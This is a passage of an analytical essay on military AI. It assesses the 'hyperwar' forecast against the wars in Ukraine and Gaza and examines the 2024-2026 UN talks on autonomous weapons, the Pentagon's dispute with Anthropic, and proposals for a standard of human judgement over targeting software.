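Kenneth Payne, who later ran the nuclear war games between language models, once held a similar view. In his 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that AI was arguably more revolutionary than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons had left the psychological essence of strategy unchanged. His later chapter in a book that grew out of an October 2022 conference in Amsterdam is more restrained. *Beyond Ukraine*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, summarises the chapter as suggesting that AI could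 change tactical decisions but may not alter the human element or the fog of war.

The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a computer may choose which tank to hit while leaders still decide why to fight and when to stop. Husain accepted part of this, telling Fifth Domain that war would remain a matter of probabilities. The main disagreement is over how many decisions count as "tactical". If machines ran every battle for a month, politicians might have little left to decide, even though war's nature, in the theorists' sense, had not changed.

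Payne's later argument therefore counts against the grander claims for hyperwar but not against the forecast that machines will do most of the fighting. The argument is also hard to test, because as long as people start wars and suffer in them, someone can say that the human element persists, however little control people have over the fighting.

Frans Osinga, a Dutch scholar of war, is more interested in why such forecasts go wrong. *The Futures of War* (Osinga, 2024) reviews three decades of Western predictions and finds that most suffered from "presentism", projecting the latest war or the newest technology forward. After the Gulf War of 1991, analysts expected precision weapons to bring quick victories. The Balkan wars made peacekeeping look like the future. Later forecasts focused on counterterrorism after 2001, counterinsurgency after Iraq and Afghanistan, and covert "hybrid" conflict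 after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

Osinga found that several predictions had partly come true in Ukraine, but with less dramatic effects than expected. Autonomous weapons had not been strategically decisive, and Russia's many cyberattacks had not produced a digital Pearl Harbor. Husain had thought in 2017 that hackers might disable an enemy's air defences without a shot being fired. Osinga writes that Russian jamming briefly neutralised Ukraine's missile batteries, but Ukraine's mobile air defences then kept Russian aircraft from controlling the sky.

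The University of Glasgow's *Is Ukraine the future of war?* compares today's forecasts with those of Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who saw early twentieth-century bombers as the future of war. Osinga's chapter, which follows the war in Ukraine into 2023, has dated in the same way. It describes artillery as the main cause of casualties, but drones had overtaken it within two years.

But Osinga's warning applies to the critics too. He calls it unwarranted to judge earlier visions of war by the war in Ukraine. The critics may therefore be wrong to conclude from that war that hyperwar is over, even if it is also a mistake to see the war as an example of hyperwar.

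### Whether Ukraine was a fair test

One defence of hyperwar is that the stalemate came from these two armies, not from a general limit on speed. Some of the evidence comes from Osinga, who notes that Russia assumed Ukraine would hardly resist, kept its plans so secret that some front-line troops received their orders only hours before crossing the border, and failed to coordinate its ground forces with its aircraft. He describes the war as a clash between two quite similar twentieth-century forces. A better army might have won in weeks, even without AI.

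This explains the failed attack on Kyiv better than it explains 2026. By then both armies had specialist drone units, experienced pilots and software that shared targets within minutes, yet the front barely moved. However, a speaker on RUSI's podcast *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credited Ukraine's improving position less to drones than to combining them better with infantry and artillery. So the quality of an army still matters a great deal. That is a reason to value training and coordination, but it gives no special support to the claim that the side with the faster machines wins.

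If Ukraine is too unusual to count as evidence against hyperwar, it can't count as evidence for it either. Kasapoglu, Schmidt, and Petraeus and Flanagan all draw general lessons from Ukraine, and they can't keep the encouraging ones while treating the stalemate as peculiar to that war.

A war over Taiwan might be a fairer test of hyperwar, because it would begin at sea and in the air. Many of the scenarios Allen and Husain described for the U.S. Naval Institute were of this kind, with barely manned fleets, long-range autonomous aircraft and submarine drones. They noted that China had been turning fighter jets from the 1950s and 1960s into drones, perhaps to overwhelm an enemy's air defences in a first wave. Fox's explanation of why wars slow down does not carry over directly to naval war, because ships can't dig trenches. A navy also depends on a small number of expensive ships, and losing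 a few in the first hour could matter more than losing dozens of tanks.

In 2017 Husain said that countries with poorly defended ships might as well keep them in port, because cheap drones would disable them. In the Black Sea, Ukraine's explosive boats went a long way towards proving him right, even against a fleet with much better defences than he had in mind. In 2025 a Ukrainian-led team played the enemy in a NATO naval exercise off Portugal, with scenarios that included defending ports and convoys. Kasapoglu reports the Ukrainians' claim that their team won all five scenarios and in one scored enough simulated hits to sink a frigate.

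None of this shows that the winning side needed machines to make its decisions. People steered the boats in the Black Sea. At 30 knots, a boat takes about five hours to get from Odesa to Sevastopol, and would take more than two to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point. Missiles are much faster, and ships already defend themselves against them automatically. The outcome might still depend on how many interceptors each side had left after the first few days. If Chinese troops got ashore, they would face a land war in cities and mountains, where Fox's argument would apply again.

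Still, the idea of hyperwar can be refuted, even if its supporters appeal to Taiwan. The idea describes a particular kind of war and implies that the side with faster, more autonomous forces should win early. A long blockade, or months of missile attacks in which people approved the main strikes, would count against it. Only a terrible war could test the idea fully, so for now the evidence has to come from exercises and smaller conflicts.

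### Refuted or postponed

The remaining defence of hyperwar is that the technology is not ready. *The future of war*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, makes this argument about the wider change in warfare, saying we have seen only initial glimpses of it. The war in Ukraine gives good reason to take this argument seriously. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025) recalls that high-tech battles were notably absent in the first years of the war, when drone-dominated war seemed to belong to the future. By 2025 both armies were mass-producing drones and had saturated the front with them. Declaring in 2026 that autonomous warfare has failed could prove as premature as declaring in 2022 that the drone revolution had failed.

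But technology improves on both sides. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a memo from the institute that published Kasapoglu's report, Fried (2025) doubts that drones will stay decisive, because armies are quickly developing ways to stop them. CSIS similarly describes jamming and drones as advancing at the same pace. Better AI could make drones more autonomous, as forecast, but if it improved defences equally, the front could stay where it is and the forecast victory would not follow.

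The claim that hyperwar is only waiting for better technology becomes an excuse when it has no date, because any war without hyperwar can then be dismissed as too early, and no war can count against the theory. Timelines have differed widely. In 2017, Husain described hyperwar as already here. In 2026, Petraeus and Flanagan expected coordinated autonomous forces "very soon", while Scharre guessed that something like hyperwar was 30 or 40 years away.

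The 2017 definition of hyperwar is wrong as a description of the war in Ukraine from 2022 to 2026, but it could still prove right as a forecast that machines will one day make most decisions in combat. The first drones that pick their own targets make that more plausible than it was in 2022. The war did more to undermine the claim that the faster side wins. A large gap in skill and technology can still produce a one-sided battle, as the Hedgehog exercise suggests. But once both sides in Ukraine had become fast, speed stopped giving either of them a decisive advantage, and more autonomy would not obviously change that.

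A testable forecast of hyperwar would need a deadline and a measure of speed that does not depend on who wins. For example, one could predict that by 2040, in a war between two industrial powers, machines will select the targets of most strikes without a person's approval, and that the side with the shorter kill-chain time will win within months even if it has fewer weapons. Petraeus and Flanagan come closest to such a forecast, and adding a date would make theirs testable.

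## Whether attention moved from autonomous weapons to decision support

Attention widened to include decision support more than it moved away from autonomous weapons. In 2024 researchers and the Red Cross published several studies of software that helps people choose targets, but diplomats and campaigners kept arguing about autonomous weapons. In 2026 those weapons were the subject of a week-long UN conference and a point of contention in a legal fight between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers.

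Attention moved if people stopped writing about autonomous weapons when they took up decision support, and it widened if they wrote about both. Alternatively, few people may have changed their minds, with different specialists following different wars. Specialists on Gaza would then have written about targeting software because Israel used it there, and those on Ukraine about drones.

A count of publications could help to tell these apart, but only if it gave totals as well as shares. If researchers published 100 papers on autonomous weapons and 10 on decision support in one year, and 100 and 60 a few years later, the share on autonomous weapons would fall from 91 to 62.5 per cent without any loss of interest in them. Titles can also mislead. "Lifting the Fog of Targeting", a 2018 article by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, has "autonomous weapons" in its subtitle, so a title search would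 count it under that heading, although it examines human control by looking at how armed forces choose targets.

### The complaint that weapons got too much attention

Nadibaidze and colleagues argued most directly for a shift in their 2024 review, writing that a "dominant focus" on autonomous weapons had "overshadowed" other military uses of AI that might be more influential. In their account, the global debate, including the UN talks, had long concentrated on the end of the targeting process, where a weapon strikes. Software that sorts intelligence is used much earlier, so it can affect which people and buildings an army considers attacking.

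The review is better evidence that some researchers wanted attention to move than that it had moved. If autonomous weapons still overshadowed other uses of AI in September 2024, when they were writing, almost a year of war in Gaza had not yet changed that.

Their footnotes do suggest that interest in decision support was growing. They cite seven works for their claims that other uses of AI might matter more than autonomous weapons and that decision support deserves more attention. Six date from 2024, and the seventh reports on a session at a February 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague. But reviewers tend to cite recent work, so these dates are weak evidence of how much earlier research existed.

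One of the seven is Ekelhof's chapter "AI Is Changing the Battlefield, but Perhaps Not How You Think", which examines how armed forces apply the law of targeting as they use more AI. Another is "Digital Targeting", an article by the war scholar Anthony King about AI, data and military intelligence. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite both for the claim that autonomy in weapons may not be the most influential military use of AI.

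Three more came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war: a report on a consultation with experts, Arthur Holland Michel's study of computers in military decision-making, and a blog post arguing that AI should support human decision-makers rather than replace them.

The ICRC widened its attention to include decision support without dropping autonomous weapons. It had published its position on autonomous weapons in 2021, and in August 2026 it joined the UN in a new appeal for international rules. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes their joint statement that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway". Two months later, the ICRC again called for rules on autonomous weapons in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

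### Ideas from before October 2023

Research on decision support predates the war in Gaza. Ekelhof's article appeared five years earlier, in 2018, and in 2020 Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli wrote a report on the human element in decisions about force for the UN's disarmament research institute. Nadibaidze and colleagues draw on both when they describe targeting as a process in which people designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. In this view, the person who fires is only one of many who exercise control, and an army can lose control at an early step even if a human still fires the weapon.

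Others had taken up decision support before the war in Gaza. The Google employees' protest against Project Maven in 2018 was about software rather than a weapon. In the same year, Allen and Husain added decision support to their definition of hyperwar. Sariel's book on human-machine teams came out in 2021, and the session on decision support in The Hague took place eight months before the Hamas attack.

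The war in Gaza added detailed accounts from officers who had used such software during a large bombing campaign, and easily understood numbers such as 37,000 names and 20 seconds. These made the subject much harder to ignore. It is less certain how much they led to the research published in 2024, because journal articles and handbook chapters can take a year or more to appear, and some may have been started before the war.

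### The UN talks, 2024 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. In November 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding (UN, 2025). The group's chairman told a UN meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

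The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

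Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already governed autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections that forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text was weakened. By Friday afternoon, the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol had become a plan for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions but left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past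 three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so the judgement that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is partisan, but other reports agree on the outcome.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. Under its 2023 mandate, the group was drafting only elements of an instrument. The Swiss chair called this advance a significant achievement. States will decide later whether the instrument will be binding, and ICRC (2026) regretted that they had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

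The survival of these talks is weaker evidence of continuing interest than it seems, because the CCW covers weapons and its expert group has a mandate on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats could not easily have switched to software that only gives advice, even if they had all come to think it more dangerous. The 2023 mandate also came about two weeks before +972 Magazine's first investigation of the Gospel.

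The November 2026 decision is better evidence because the diplomats knew by then about the software used in Gaza and Iran. About 100 countries still put their effort into a treaty on autonomous weapons. But some campaigners had widened their case. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase includes software that identifies targets for people to attack, which a narrower campaign against killer robots would have left out.

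### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also disagreed over autonomous weapons. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

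The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted Claude's use by the armed forces and contractors doing Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of the company.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge replied that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not that kind of risk under the law. In November, Morse (2026)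 argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The dispute suggests that concern about autonomous weapons had not faded, since the company was willing to risk a large contract partly over them. However, neither of the two assurances covered software that recommends targets abroad for people to approve. The main argument was therefore about a use the company wanted to rule out, rather than the military's existing use of Claude to help process targets.

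The company can still hold, reasonably and without contradiction, that a person should make the final decision and that software may help with everything before it. But this view depends on the person really deciding, and the record of rushed approvals gives reason to doubt that this always happens.

### Different wars, overlapping specialists

To some extent, different specialists followed each war. Much of the detailed work on Israel's targeting software came from journalists with sources in Israeli intelligence and from researchers who study the laws of war. Bondar's work on Ukraine drew on drone manufacturers and military officials and dealt mainly with jamming and navigation.

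Many people and organisations worked on both autonomous weapons and decision support. Nadibaidze and colleagues treat Ukraine as one of their three main cases of decision support, alongside Project Maven and the Israeli systems. Human Rights Watch examined the software used in Gaza and also campaigned against autonomous weapons, as the ICRC did. Scharre wrote a book about autonomous weapons and by 2026 was writing about language models that mislead analysts. These overlaps suggest that the groups did not each keep to one war.

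Specialists' attention probably depended more on the news than on their backgrounds. When Nadibaidze and colleagues were writing in 2024, the officers' accounts of Lavender were a few months old, and reports of fully autonomous attacks in Ukraine were few and hard to check. In 2026, the Iran war and the Minab school strike drew attention to Maven, while the Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia drew it to drones that pick their own targets. Farge mentions growing alarm about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as background to the Geneva talks.

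Attention may therefore shift back and forth with events. A study ending in late 2024 might have found a move towards decision support, while one covering only November 2026 might have found hardly any.

### What a ban on autonomous weapons would leave out

The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support affects what a treaty would cover. Under UN guidance quoted by JURIST, a system is an autonomous weapon only if it engages targets without human intervention. A ban based on this definition would not cover software that only recommends targets for a person to approve, however quickly the person approves them.

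A ban on autonomous weapons would cover the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia if its software chose the target, as Ukraine says it did. The ban would not cover Lavender, which listed tens of thousands of people. Whether a system is covered does not depend on how many people it puts at risk.

Decision support is still subject to the laws of war. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions to spare civilians, whether they use software or paper maps. That is much of the argument for relying on existing law. Most governments at the conference answered that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Existing law forbids careless attacks, but it doesn't specify how long an officer must look at a computer's recommendation or what evidence the officer must see.

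A ban could also make this worse. Suppose an army has a drone that finds and strikes vehicles by itself. If a treaty outlawed it, the army could require an operator to confirm each target within two seconds. The drone would then have a human in the loop and might escape the ban, although the operator had no time to check anything. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define human intervention, so it would need a standard for human judgement even if it covered only weapons.

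### One standard for both

Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend starting with people rather than machines. They argue that debates about decision support and about AI in weapons both concern how people and machines share decisions about force. They want practical guidance and training so that people exercise a high level of judgement and critically assess the software's output. They also want international efforts to strengthen the human role through binding law, standards that practitioners develop themselves, or both. The ICRC similarly calls for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

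Suppose a rule required each strike to be judged by someone with enough time, information and authority to refuse it. To show how this differs from a ban, the table applies the invented rule to four systems, assuming the reported facts about each are correct.

| System | Does a ban on autonomous weapons forbid it? | Does the judgement rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya drone that picks its own target | Yes | Yes |
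| Drone with terminal guidance, after a pilot has checked and marked the target | No | Probably not |
| Lavender with a 20-second check | No | Yes |
| Maven with staff who double-check its recommendations | No | Probably not |

The two rules differ only on Lavender. The judgement rule would forbid an army from using the software unless officers properly checked each name. It would still allow ordinary help such as maps and fuel calculations, which there is no good reason to ban.

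The main objection to using one standard for autonomous weapons and decision support is that it would obscure whether a person approved the target at all. That question has a yes or no answer, unlike the question of whether the person thought hard enough. Investigators can sometimes find physical evidence of autonomy, such as the missing antenna on the Molniya drone, but they can't tell from wreckage what an officer was thinking. An army accused of rushing its approvals could always say that its officers were experienced and had seen enough to decide.

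States can also agree to such words and then interpret them as adding no new obligations. Turkey told the UN expert group that references to control and human judgement in its text "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law. It added that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government that would refuse a ban might readily promise human judgement on those terms.

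Adding decision support to a treaty on autonomous weapons would also give more governments a reason to refuse, because the United States, Israel and Ukraine already rely on such software in war. Russia would not agree even to negotiate about autonomous weapons, which were still experimental in Ukraine in late 2026. Further delay could let these weapons spread before any rule existed.

However, autonomous weapons are harder to define than this objection implies. The Russian V2U drone could reportedly select its own targets, but an operator may also have been able to control it. Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to approve an area and a kind of target in advance and leave the rest to machines. Some lawyers would call that a human decision, while others would call the machines autonomous weapons. To settle such cases, a treaty would have to define how specific a person's decision must be.

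A judgement standard could rely on records instead of anyone's state of mind. An army could record how long an officer had a target on screen, what evidence the software displayed and how often the officer rejected a recommendation. These records could prove that an officer had not thought carefully, though not that the officer had. An outside investigator would need access to them, which armed forces have so far been unwilling to give.

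Keeping the two rules separate would avoid much of the blurring. Diplomats could keep seeking a ban on the most dangerous autonomous weapons, narrowly defined, while armed forces adopted standards for human judgement that covered both weapons and software. If one effort failed, it would not delay the other.

The ban may have to come from outside the CCW. Farge reports that some observers and former military officers want states to consider a new process that does not need everyone's consent. States took that route for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither the United States nor Russia joined the resulting treaties. An army can adopt standards for human judgement without a treaty by changing its own orders, for example to set a minimum review time or require a second source for each target. The Israeli army reportedly loosened its checks this way at the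 start of the war in Gaza.
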